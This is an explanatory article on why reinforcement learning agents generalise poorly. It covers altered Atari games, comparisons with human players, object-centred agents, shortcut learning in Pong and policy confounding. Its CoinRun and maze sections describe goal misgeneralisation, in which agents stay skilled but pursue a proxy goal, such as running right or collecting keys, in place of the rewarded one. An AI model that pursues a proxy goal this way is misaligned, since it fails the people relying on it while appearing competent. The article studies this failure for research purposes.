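# Why reinforcement learning agents generalise worse than people, and what meta-learning and varied training environments change

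## What does it mean for a trained agent to generalise?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, often a video game or a simulated robot, and receives a numerical reward based on how well it does. Over many tries, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Agents trained this way have beaten the standard human scores on whole collections of video games. An agent generalises if it also does well in situations that differ from the ones it trained in, and agents have been much less successful at this.

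Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent on Breakout, the Atari game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. After 43 million frames, the agent scored 302 points. They then added a brick-sized rectangle to the background. The ball, the paddle and the scoring worked as before, but the agent's score fell to 3. Diagonal lines down the left side of the screen reduced it to 0. The agent could still steer the paddle. When Gamrian and Goldberg added a second network that redrew each altered frame to look like the original game, the same agent scored 362 on the rectangle version with no further training of its own.

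They assumed that a human player would hardly notice the rectangle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) later tested both people and agents on altered Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The people mostly kept or raised their scores, while the agents' scores fell.

### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step the agent receives an observation (in Breakout, the picture on the screen) and chooses an action, such as moving the paddle left. The environment returns a reward and a new observation, and this repeats until the game ends. One run from start to end is an attempt, which most papers call an "episode". The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

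The quantity that training tries to increase is the return, the sum of the rewards in one attempt. Many algorithms discount later rewards, so that the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored at once. Since the game or the policy may involve chance, algorithms aim at the expected return, the average over many attempts.

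The standard formal description of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states S, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward rule R(s, a, s′), the reward for that step.

The last part of a Markov decision process is a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent often sees less than the full state. A still frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so a policy may need several recent frames or a memory.

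This definition doesn't require generalisation, because the agent trains on one task and is scored on that same task. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that much of the field worked this way, on Atari games and simulated robots, while researchers in other branches of machine learning routinely tested models on data held back from training.

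### Families of tasks and the generalisation gap

Studying generalisation requires more than one task. Kirk and colleagues use the contextual Markov decision process, a family of tasks indexed by a context. The context stays fixed during an attempt but may change between attempts. It can set the starting state, the transition rule, the reward rule and how the state looks to the agent. Only the set of actions is the same across all contexts.

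What counts as the context depends on the problem. In Procgen, a suite of games from OpenAI in which a program generates each level from a random seed, the context is the seed. For a simulated robot, it might be the colours of the scene, the angle of the camera, or physical quantities such as mass and friction. For a self-driving car, it would include the weather, the city and the destination. The agent may or may not be told the context. A car has to know its destination, for example, but it usually has to work out how slippery the road is.

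The experimenter then splits the contexts into a training set and a test set. In the usual Procgen protocol an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and the test draws levels from the full range that the program can produce. The generalisation gap of a policy π is

gap(π) = expected return on training contexts − expected return on test contexts.

Suppose an agent trains on four levels of a game and averages 10, 9, 9 and 8 points on them, a mean of 9. On four new levels it averages 8, 6, 4 and 2, a mean of 5. Its gap, the difference between the two means, is 4. A second agent averages 5.5 on the training levels and 5 on the new ones, so its gap is only 0.5, but it plays the new levels no better than the first. An agent that presses buttons at random might average 1 on both sets and have no gap.

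For this reason, Kirk and colleagues recommend test return as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. The gap can also mislead, because even an agent that had learned the game perfectly would show one if the four new levels were harder. Human scores on both versions give some idea of whether the change made the game harder.

Training return alone is a worse guide to generalisation than either measure. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) compared several algorithms on simulated control tasks. They found that the usual practice of picking the algorithm with the best training return led to the wrong choice when the aim was generalisation.

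### Kinds of change

The parts of a Markov decision process give a rough way to sort the changes an agent may meet.

| Kind of change | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | how the state looks to the agent | bricks in a new colour |
| Layout | where things are when an attempt starts | a new maze |
| Dynamics | the transition rule | a heavier robot, a slippery floor |
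| Goal | the reward rule | the same town, another destination |
| Interface | the form in which observations arrive or actions go out | swapped buttons, a software tool with renamed commands |
| Rules never met | a mechanism that no training task contained | a first encounter with keys and locked doors |

The last two rows do not fit the formalism well. A context cannot change the set of actions, so a new controller is, strictly speaking, a new family of tasks, and a rule that no training task contained may lie outside any family the experimenter had in mind. The other rows can overlap. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of Breakout with the paddle a few pixels higher. This changes the layout, but it also leaves less time to meet the ball. An agent trained with the algorithm that Gamrian and Goldberg used averaged 0.6 points on this version. The paper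 reports no score for that agent on the ordinary game after the same short training, so we cannot tell how much of the failure the move caused.

Researchers have studied some of these changes more than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 varied the starting state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. None varied only the reward. The older literature therefore covers new levels and new colours much more thoroughly than new goals.

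Generalisation depends on how far the test conditions are from the training conditions, as well as on how they differ in kind. When the context is a measurable quantity, a test inside the training range requires interpolation and a test outside it requires extrapolation. For example, an agent trained with friction between 0.5 and 1.0 interpolates at 0.7 and extrapolates at 1.5. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared the two on six simulated control tasks, using one range of physical parameters for training and a more extreme range for testing, and confirmed that extrapolation was harder than interpolation.

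When several quantities vary, there is a case between interpolation and extrapolation, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. For example, an agent may have trained with light robots on every kind of floor and with robots of every weight on carpet, and then meet a fairly heavy robot on a fairly slippery floor. It has seen that weight and that floor before, but never together. Level seeds don't allow these distinctions, because the difference between two seed numbers doesn't measure how different the levels are. A Procgen score therefore shows how well an agent copes with new levels, but not how far those levels are from the ones it trained on.

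### Worse than people in what sense?

The claim that agents generalise worse than people can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

Generalising worse can mean poorer zero-shot transfer, which is performance on the changed task at the first attempt, with no practice on it. The fall from 302 points to 3 is an example.

Generalising worse can also mean slower few-shot adaptation. A person confused by the altered game might adapt within a few rounds. Gamrian and Goldberg gave their trained agent 60 million more frames on each altered version, which is more than eleven days of continuous play at Atari's 60 frames a second. In the best cases, it needed as long as a new agent trained from scratch. In others, the earlier training held it back. On the rectangle version, new agents reliably passed 300 points, while the already trained ones struggled to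 pass 200.

It can also mean that agents need more experience than people to learn a task from scratch. Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. On the game Alien, where the human reference is about 7,128 points, the score tables in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) show that Agent57 had reached only 3,094 after a billion frames, or more than six months of play. After 90 billion frames, some 47 years, it scored 252,890. A later agent, MEME, reached 41,049 after 200 million frames, which is still more than a month. The volunteers whom Blüml and colleagues recruited had 10 to 15 minutes of practice before their scores counted. The comparison favours people, though, because adults don't learn a new game entirely from scratch. They can draw on a lifetime of seeing and handling things.

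An agent can improve in one of these respects while getting worse in another. For example, meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent over many tasks so that it learns each new one quickly. According to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), the agent may adapt to a new task within a handful of attempts, where an ordinary algorithm might need hundreds of thousands of steps, but the training beforehand takes far more data.

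### The human-normalised score

Most comparisons between agents and people on Atari use a single number, the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

A human-normalised score of 0 matches random button-pressing, and a score of 1, or 100%, matches the human reference player. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human scores 30.5. These figures date from the 2010s, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses them. Gamrian and Goldberg's agent scores 302, which normalises to (302 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 10.4, or about 1,040%. With the rectangle in the background, it scores 3, which normalises to (3 − 1.7) / 28.8, or about 5%.

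The second figure assumes that a human would still score 30.5 on the altered game. Researchers often have to make this kind of assumption. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) makes it explicitly and notes that testing people would be the correct method.

"Human" is also a low bar here, because it means the score of one reference player. On the same scale, the median world record across 58 Atari games is about 4,400%, according to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019). An agent at 1,040% is therefore still below the best people.

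The more serious limitation is that all the numbers in the formula normally come from the training game, so a high score is not evidence of transfer. The original Atari emulator is fully deterministic. Toromanoff and colleagues note that an algorithm could therefore reach a high score by memorising a good sequence of button presses, without reacting to the screen. Later protocols guard against this by repeating the agent's previous action at random, but this tests for only one crude kind of memorising.

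Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the clearest demonstration that agents with equal training scores can generalise very differently. They trained Breakout agents with several standard algorithms, three of which (A2C, PPO and QR-DQN) reached about 400 points. When they changed the colour of the bricks, the QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the A2C and PPO agents were unaffected. An agent's fragility therefore depends on the algorithm and on the change, so we should not read too much into the opening example.

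### Language-model agents

The agents described so far start with random weights and learn only from their game or simulator. Developers of language-model agents first train a large neural network to predict text, and often images too, on a vast collection of human writing, then train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, web browsing or games. The loop is the same, but an observation may be a web page or a screenshot, and an action may be a line of text or a call to a software tool. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries messages back and forth and may store the agent's notes.

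Agents can fail when their task or environment changes. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), a vision-language agent trained on Pac-Man cleared 77 of 96 games at one stage of the task and 0 of 96 at the next. The new stage had a different maze of a different size, with 192 ordinary pellets instead of 118. It was also longer, so the result reflects both poor transfer and greater difficulty. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests 21 models that use software tools under 22 kinds of alteration. Changes to rewards and transitions caused the largest losses, regardless of the model's size or family.

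Training and test contexts are harder to separate for agents built on language models. Someone who trains a Breakout agent from scratch knows every frame it has seen, but a language model's training text may include the manual, the strategy guide and the source code of a game that is supposed to be new to it. A good first attempt might then reflect learning from text, reinforcement learning on other tasks, or both. To tell them apart, an experiment has to compare the model before and after the reinforcement learning.

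## How do agents and people cope when a game they know is changed?

A drop in an agent's score is evidence of poor transfer only if the altered game is no harder than the original, which early studies had trouble ensuring. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used the mode and difficulty switches built into Atari games. Agents trained on one setting did poorly on others, but the switches alter core features of a game, such as how fast the traffic moves, and some settings are harder.

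In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on their own copy of the game Amidar. The player runs along the lines of a grid, earns points for crossing each segment for the first time, and avoids five enemies. A DQN estimates the return from each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The researchers then filled in one segment before the game began, which should have helped because it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. Instead, its reward fell about tenfold. Every training game had begun with an empty grid, so the agent had never met that starting position. The researchers also trained separate agents on each altered version and used their scores as a benchmark, to allow for differences in difficulty between the test conditions.

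That benchmark compares agents only with other agents. Blüml and colleagues tested people on the same alterations and chose ones that mostly made the games easier.

### Simplifying a game through the console's memory

The Atari 2600 stores the state of play, including the characters' positions, the remaining lives and the score, in 128 bytes of memory. HackAtari, the software behind the study, overwrites some of those bytes while the game runs in an emulator. For example, if a byte holds a car's position, writing the same number into it after every step keeps the car still. The rest of the game's program runs as before.

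The method reaches only what the memory holds. In Kangaroo it can stop the monkeys from appearing, but it can't move the ladders, because their positions are not in memory, as Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAXtari*. Memory changes therefore lend themselves to removing or freezing things, and this often makes a game easier. Three of the alterations in the study were:

- Freeway. The player guides a chicken across a road full of traffic. HackAtari stops the cars.
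- Kangaroo. A mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. HackAtari removes the enemies.
- Frostbite. The player hops across drifting blocks of ice to build an igloo. HackAtari holds the ice still.

If an agent that can dodge moving cars in Freeway scores worse when the cars are parked, added difficulty can't be the reason. This reasoning doesn't apply to all 15 games in the study. On their poster, Blüml and colleagues separate changes that strictly simplify a game from those that leave its difficulty as it was. Kangaroo is also a less clear case than Freeway because the player earns points for punching monkeys, so removing them takes away some of the available reward along with the danger.

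### The study and its results

The agents trained on 200 million frames of each original game, which is about 39 days of continuous play. Six types of agent learned from screen pixels: DQN, three variants of it, PPO and IMPALA. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly, and IMPALA was designed to learn from many copies of a game in parallel. The experimenters then froze the agents' weights and scored the agents on the altered games.

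People had 10 to 15 minutes to practise the original game, then played it for 15 minutes that counted. They were then given a page of text describing what had changed, and played the altered version for another 15 minutes. Of 160 participants, 128 remained after exclusions, although the main text also gives this number as 134. The preprint, posted in May 2025, had not been revised by January 2026 to resolve the discrepancy. If each person played only one game, which is likely given the length of a session, each human average is based on eight or nine players.

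People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games and lower in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. So in at least eight games, people improved while IMPALA lost more than half its score. On average, human-normalised scores fell by 0.5 for IMPALA and by 1.0 to 1.4 for the other five pixel-based agents.

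Even within one game, the agents failed after some changes but not others. Blüml and colleagues single out crossing Freeway's road with no moving traffic as one of the tasks that defeat agents, yet IMPALA kept its score in one of the versions with stopped cars.

### Agents that see objects instead of pixels

One possible explanation is that pixel-based agents never learn that the screen shows separate objects. If so, giving agents a description of the objects should help. Object-centred agents receive such a description from another program, for instance as a list of each object's type, position and velocity.

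Blüml and colleagues included four such designs. Two kept a picture but reduced it to the outlines of objects, and two worked from lists of object properties. Recolouring the game had no effect on them because their policies received no colour information. They still failed on most changes to the gameplay. Their average drops in score were between 0.2 and 0.7 on the human-normalised scale, mostly no better than IMPALA's 0.5. The size of the drop also depends on the agent's starting score.

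*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, traces part of the trouble to how the lists gave positions. Object-centred agents usually receive each position as coordinates on the screen. The paper's example is Asterix, a game in which the player collects objects such as cauldrons. A cauldron five pixels to the player's right calls for the same move wherever the two are on the screen, but the coordinates are different at every location, so the agent has to learn the response again each time.

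Their remedy is to subtract the position of a chosen object, the anchor, from every other position. In most games the anchor is the player's character. If p is an object's position and a is the anchor's, the agent receives p − a. Shifting the whole scene by an amount b then changes nothing, because

(p + b) − (a + b) = p − a.

They subtract velocities in the same way.

Derstroff and colleagues trained agents for 40 million frames on 13 Atari games and tested them, with no further learning, on HackAtari alterations of ten. Most of these were not the alterations used in the human study. They measured the share of performance that each agent retained:

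retained = (altered score − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score).

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so an agent that falls from 18 to −20 keeps 1 of its 39 points above the minimum, or about 3%. Across the ten alterations, two agents with screen coordinates lost 30% and 62% of their performance, while the same two designs with relative coordinates lost 4% and 7%.

These averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, so they can hide a collapse in a few games. The per-game scores below are for a pixel-based PPO agent and for two agents with the same object-reading network, one using screen coordinates and the other using relative coordinates.

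| Game and alteration | Pixels | Objects, screen coordinates | Objects, relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 32 → 32 |
| Pong, opponent hidden | 17 → 17 | 18 → −20 | 13 → 14 |
| Breakout, gravity added | 205 → 185 | 323 → 273 | 330 → 277 |
| Frostbite, ice floes moved | 285 → 46 | 258 → 118 | 261 → 215 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 3,907 → 466 | 217 → 413 | 2,449 → 214 |

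Relative coordinates let the agent cope with the changes to Freeway and Pong, but not with the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, where it lost 91% of its score, about as much as the pixel-based agent. Knowing where a ghost is relative to the player doesn't tell an agent which corridors are open. The agent with screen coordinates scored slightly higher in the new maze, but this means little because it had barely learned the original game.

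The gains also depended on human help. The experimenters picked the anchor for each game by hand, and the agents got their object lists from the console's memory, without the mistakes that a vision system would make. In Tag, a simple chasing game that Derstroff and colleagues built, an agent caught its target 22.4 times per attempt when anchored on its own position, but only 1.4 times when anchored on a fixed landmark. Object lists can also create a weakness that pixels don't have. When the experimenters shuffled the order of the list without changing the scene, the agents with the simpler network lost 85% to 93% of their performance.

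### Is the comparison with people fair?

The people in the HackAtari study could learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game, but the agents could not. The agents' scores therefore measure only zero-shot transfer, while the human scores also include few-shot adaptation. Scoring only each person's first attempt would have made the comparison fairer.

Letting the agents learn for as long as people did would probably have made little difference. Fifteen minutes of play is 54,000 frames, about 0.03% of the agents' earlier training, and Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent adapted poorly even with more than a thousand times as much extra play. So the objection weakens the claim that people transfer better immediately, but not the claim that they cope better within fifteen minutes.

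Practice is a more serious problem for the comparison. The agents had stopped learning, but the people had played for less than half an hour when they switched to the altered game, and many would have scored higher in the next 15 minutes whichever version they played. In Pong, people's scores were close to those of random play, so they could hardly fall. A second group that played the original game in both periods would show how much of the gain came from practice.

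Practice could also have hidden a real loss. If an alteration halved a person's score, practice would have had to double it in the same 15 minutes to keep it steady. That is possible for a beginner in some games, but it is an unlikely explanation for 13 games out of 15. In the two games where people did worse, the alteration outweighed any gains from practice. This suggests that it made those games harder, so an agent's losses there are weak evidence of poor transfer.

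People also had the page of text. Someone who had read that the cars would not move could plan the crossing before it started, whereas the agents had no warning and could not have used one. Because the people knew what had changed, their result does not measure how fast people notice a change.

Another limit of the study is that it scores agents and people against their own earlier performance. A Breakout agent that falls from 400 points to 200 has lost half its score but still has more than six times the human reference score. The study shows that agents lose skill when the game changes, but determining whether agents or people play the altered version better requires comparing their absolute scores in each game.

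None of this explains the agents' losses. Their weights were frozen, so neither practice nor fatigue could affect them, and the strict simplifications made the task easier. An agent that loses most of its points under those conditions must have been relying on something that the change removed. The human results support a more modest conclusion, that people who are told about a change and have a few minutes to get used to it seldom do worse than before. The size of their improvement means little without a control for practice.

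### How often do agents fail?

How often alterations defeat an agent depends heavily on who picks them. In the tests by Derstroff and colleagues, the pixel-based PPO agent lost an average of only 7% of its score across ten altered games. It kept at least 84% of its score in eight of them but collapsed in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. When the experimenters moved the whole picture slightly within its empty border, cutting nothing off, the same agent lost 88%, though a person might not see the difference. Its Breakout score fell from 205 to 9.

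Editing a game's memory could itself cause some failures, if it puts the game into states its program was never meant to handle. Delfosse and colleagues avoided this by rewriting the games from scratch, so that they could change the rules directly. They trained PPO agents from pixels on 15 rewritten games, not all of them the same as those in the human study, and tested them on modified versions without further training. Scores fell on most of the modifications. In several games, the agents failed even when the change simplified the game or redrew characters without altering their behaviour. Faulty memory edits therefore do not explain the failures in general, although this test covers only one algorithm and comes from the same laboratory.

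Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some modifications change a game's goal, its difficulty or the best way to play it, which makes a drop in score ambiguous. They recommend reporting results separately for changes in appearance, dynamics and reward, and separating simplifications from harder variants. A single average over all of them would mostly reflect the mix of changes the experimenter chose.

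## Why do agents come to rely on accidents of their training environment?

In Pong, researchers have worked out what agents were relying on when they failed in an altered version of the game.

### A shortcut in Pong

In the video game Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls one paddle and the computer controls the other. Blüml and colleagues describe how the computer moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, which keeps the paddle nearly level with the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) ran the game for 100,000 frames with random button presses, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore use the height of the opponent's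 paddle to estimate the height of the ball.

Blüml and colleagues inspected object-centred agents, whose decisions a person can follow, and found that they relied on the opponent's paddle in Pong. These agents choose actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the objects and the distances between them. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both these agents and ordinary pixel-based ones fell to the level of random play. Performance also drops when the opponent stays visible but stops moving while the ball approaches the agent, so the unfamiliar look of a screen with a missing paddle is unlikely to be the only cause.

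Training doesn't correct an agent that follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the reward depends only on how the agent moves its own paddle. As long as the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height in every state that training visits, a policy that follows either one chooses almost the same actions, encounters the same frames and collects the same return. An algorithm that adjusts weights to raise the return therefore doesn't steer training towards following the ball. Two trained agents scored almost the same on ordinary Pong. One, whose object list left out the opponent and a few irrelevant details such as colours, averaged 17.5 points, and the other, which had the full list, averaged 17.2. Only the agent with the shorter list could still play when the opponent disappeared.

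When different policies earn the same return, details of the network and the training decide which one an agent learns. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that their agents relied on the opponent's paddle because it was a steadier signal than the ball, which flickers on the screen. But agents don't always learn this shortcut. In later tests by Derstroff and colleagues, a pixel-based agent performed just as well when the opponent was hidden.

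Researchers often check a network with an importance map, an image that marks the parts of the screen that most influence its output. The map doesn't show how the network uses those parts. The maps for the Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with good play, since a good player watches the ball and aims away from the opponent. But an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball can produce the same map as one that uses it to aim.

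### The wrong goal, pursued competently

The Pong agents became helpless when their shortcut failed, but other agents keep their skill and use it to reach the wrong place. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

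Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels and then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent remains capable in a new situation but its behaviour serves a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

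The share of coins collected can hide the problem, because many coins lie on the agent's route. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, better avoidance of monsters and lava could account for the difference. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy to which it was invisible, so the coin may have attracted them a little.

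To say that an agent pursues a goal is to describe its behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues offer a way to make the description exact. Take the path τ that the agent follows in the test. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path for something that acts to reach a goal, averaged over many possible goals. Let p_dev(τ) be its probability for a device that merely reacts to what is in front of it, averaged over many possible sets of reactions. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and, on average,

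p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

They calculated both quantities for artificial paths on a 20-by-20 grid. Paths straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for random paths from an unfamiliar start. The calculation is intractable in a game as complex as CoinRun, so the diagnosis there relies on observing the agents' behaviour.

A small amount of variety in the coin's position made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. The 100,000 original levels had differed in almost every other way, but in all of them running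 right earned the same reward as fetching the coin.

How many exceptions does training need? Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why a few may not be enough. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a fraction α of training levels separates the right goal from the wrong one. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so

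expected loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

If training stops once average return is within ε of the best possible, it can stop at this policy when α ≤ ε. For instance, if exceptions make up 1% of levels, the policy loses at most 0.01 of average return. The proof shows only that training can end with the wrong goal.

In experiments with one maze game, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept heading for the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another version, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to stop agents from heading for the dish instead of the cheese. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

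Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing training levels by regret, which is how far an agent's return falls short of the best achievable return. An agent with the wrong goal has the highest regret on the levels that expose it. With this method, it was enough for 1% of levels in the corner maze to be exceptions. The method was less reliable in a game with keys and chests, where one version did worse than random sampling because its estimate of the best achievable return was inaccurate.

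An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't match the reward perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues built a version of an earlier game of keys and chests in which only opening a chest earns a reward and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was most of the task. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. One likely reason is that keys gave the agents something to aim for more often than the reward did.

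Different parts of a single agent can come to rely on different accidents. PPO, the algorithm in these experiments, trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, whose estimates of the return guide the actor's training. In CoinRun, the critic learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor, however, had learned to go right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor carried on through it in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, moving past the spot where the critic's estimates were highest.

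### Which accident wins?

When several cues predict reward equally well, it would be useful to know in advance which one an agent will learn to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same question on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, 96 of them on one object first and then on another. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it. In contrast to the earlier result, shape usually guided the choice more than colour. Crosses attracted the agents most and the colour black attracted them least. The two results suggest that no simple rule such as "networks prefer colour"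 will hold across designs and objects.

The choices were far from random, however. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and those scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Features of the first training object kept some of their attraction after the second stage of training, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned much less about the second's new features. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses would mainly strengthen its preference for crosses. These experiments used toy mazes, but they give a reason to doubt that further training in a corrected environment will simply erase the effects of an earlier accident.

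### The uncertainty that training hides

A finite set of training levels always leaves an agent uncertain about some aspects of its environment. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that standard reinforcement learning handles this badly because it trains the agent as if nothing were uncertain. In a plain-language account of the paper, Ghosh (2021) illustrates this with a guessing game.

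The agent sees a picture and has to name what it shows. A correct guess ends the attempt. A wrong one costs a penalty, and the agent guesses again at the same picture. On the training pictures, the best policy is to give the right label at once, and since that label never changes, the policy needs neither memory nor a second choice. Now the agent meets a new picture. Suppose that what it learned in training supports three labels with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1:

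| Policy | Chance of ever succeeding | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeat the likeliest label | 0.5 | no finite average |
| Guess at random each time, with the best fixed odds | 1 | about 2.7 |
| Eliminate labels, likeliest first | 1 | 1.6 |

An agent that eliminates each wrong label after trying it needs an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.6 guesses. An agent that keeps repeating the label it rates most likely is right on the first guess half the time and never right otherwise. Yet repetition earns the most on the training pictures, because the agent already knows every answer there.

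More training on the same pictures doesn't help, because the policy is already optimal on them. Better recognition of new pictures would make the failure rarer, but the agent would still repeat any mistake it made. Ordinary image classification is different because the model answers only once, so it has no chance to use feedback that it was wrong.

The general argument replaces labels with whole environments. Call the training levels D. Many environments M agree with everything the agent saw in D but differ elsewhere, and P(M | D) is the probability of each, given the training levels. The policy π that generalises best on average is the one that maximises

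the average over M, weighted by P(M | D), of the expected return of π in M.

The agent isn't told which M it is in, so the test is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent lacks some of the information that determines what will happen. Ghosh and colleagues call it an epistemic POMDP because the hidden information is a fact about the environment rather than an object on the screen. An agent may see every wall of a maze from above and still be uncertain how to act in it. The best policies for such problems generally use memory and sometimes take an action mainly to gain information.

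Standard training produces neither habit. Ghosh describes maze agents that take a wrong step in a new maze, such as walking into a wall, and then repeat it indefinitely. What the agent sees hasn't changed, so a policy without memory has no basis for trying something else. The same reasoning applies to CoinRun, where an agent working by elimination would reach the end of a level, find that the level had not ended and go back for the coin. Langosco's agents had no memory and saw one frame at a time, so they had no record of what they had already tried.

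The argument describes an ideal policy more than a way to find one, since nobody can compute P(M | D) for a realistic game. Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with LEEP, an algorithm that resamples the training levels to represent different possible environments. LEEP generalised better than PPO on four Procgen games. The ideal policy also depends on which environments P(M | D) covers. If it gives no weight to environments in which the coin moves, even an agent following the ideal policy has no reason to look for the coin.

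### An agent that selects its own data

Unlike a program that learns to classify photographs, a reinforcement learning agent influences the data it learns from, because its actions determine which states it sees next. As its policy settles, it meets the same few situations repeatedly, and this can create false cues that the environment itself doesn't contain.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and demonstrate it in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal once, at the start, that indicates which of two goals at the far end will earn the reward. It has a memory and always knows its location. With practice, the agent takes the upper route after one signal and the lower route after the other. From then on, it can infer the correct goal from its location, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward. This correlation between location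 and signal comes entirely from the agent's own habits, and would not exist if the agent wandered at random.

The experimenters then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one route to the other. Its return fell, because it could no longer choose the correct goal. Every position it slipped into was also reachable in the original maze. Unlike the Pong shortcut, which depended on the opponent's programming, this false cue arose even though the environment was faultless and the reward was well chosen.

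Methods that learn only from the current policy's experience, such as PPO, are the most exposed to this problem. Others, including DQN, also reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy, which covers a wider range of states. Even so, the DQN agents that Witty and colleagues tested on Amidar did badly in positions just off their usual path. They consistently overestimated how much they would score from such positions, while their estimates for familiar positions were about right. An agent that seldom visits a state gets few chances to correct its estimate. When moved to a random starting point, the agents often stood still until an enemy caught them.

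Longer training on the same game made these agents slightly worse in altered positions. Forcing them off their usual path helped most. When each training game started with 50 random actions, they earned almost twice as much reward in the altered positions.

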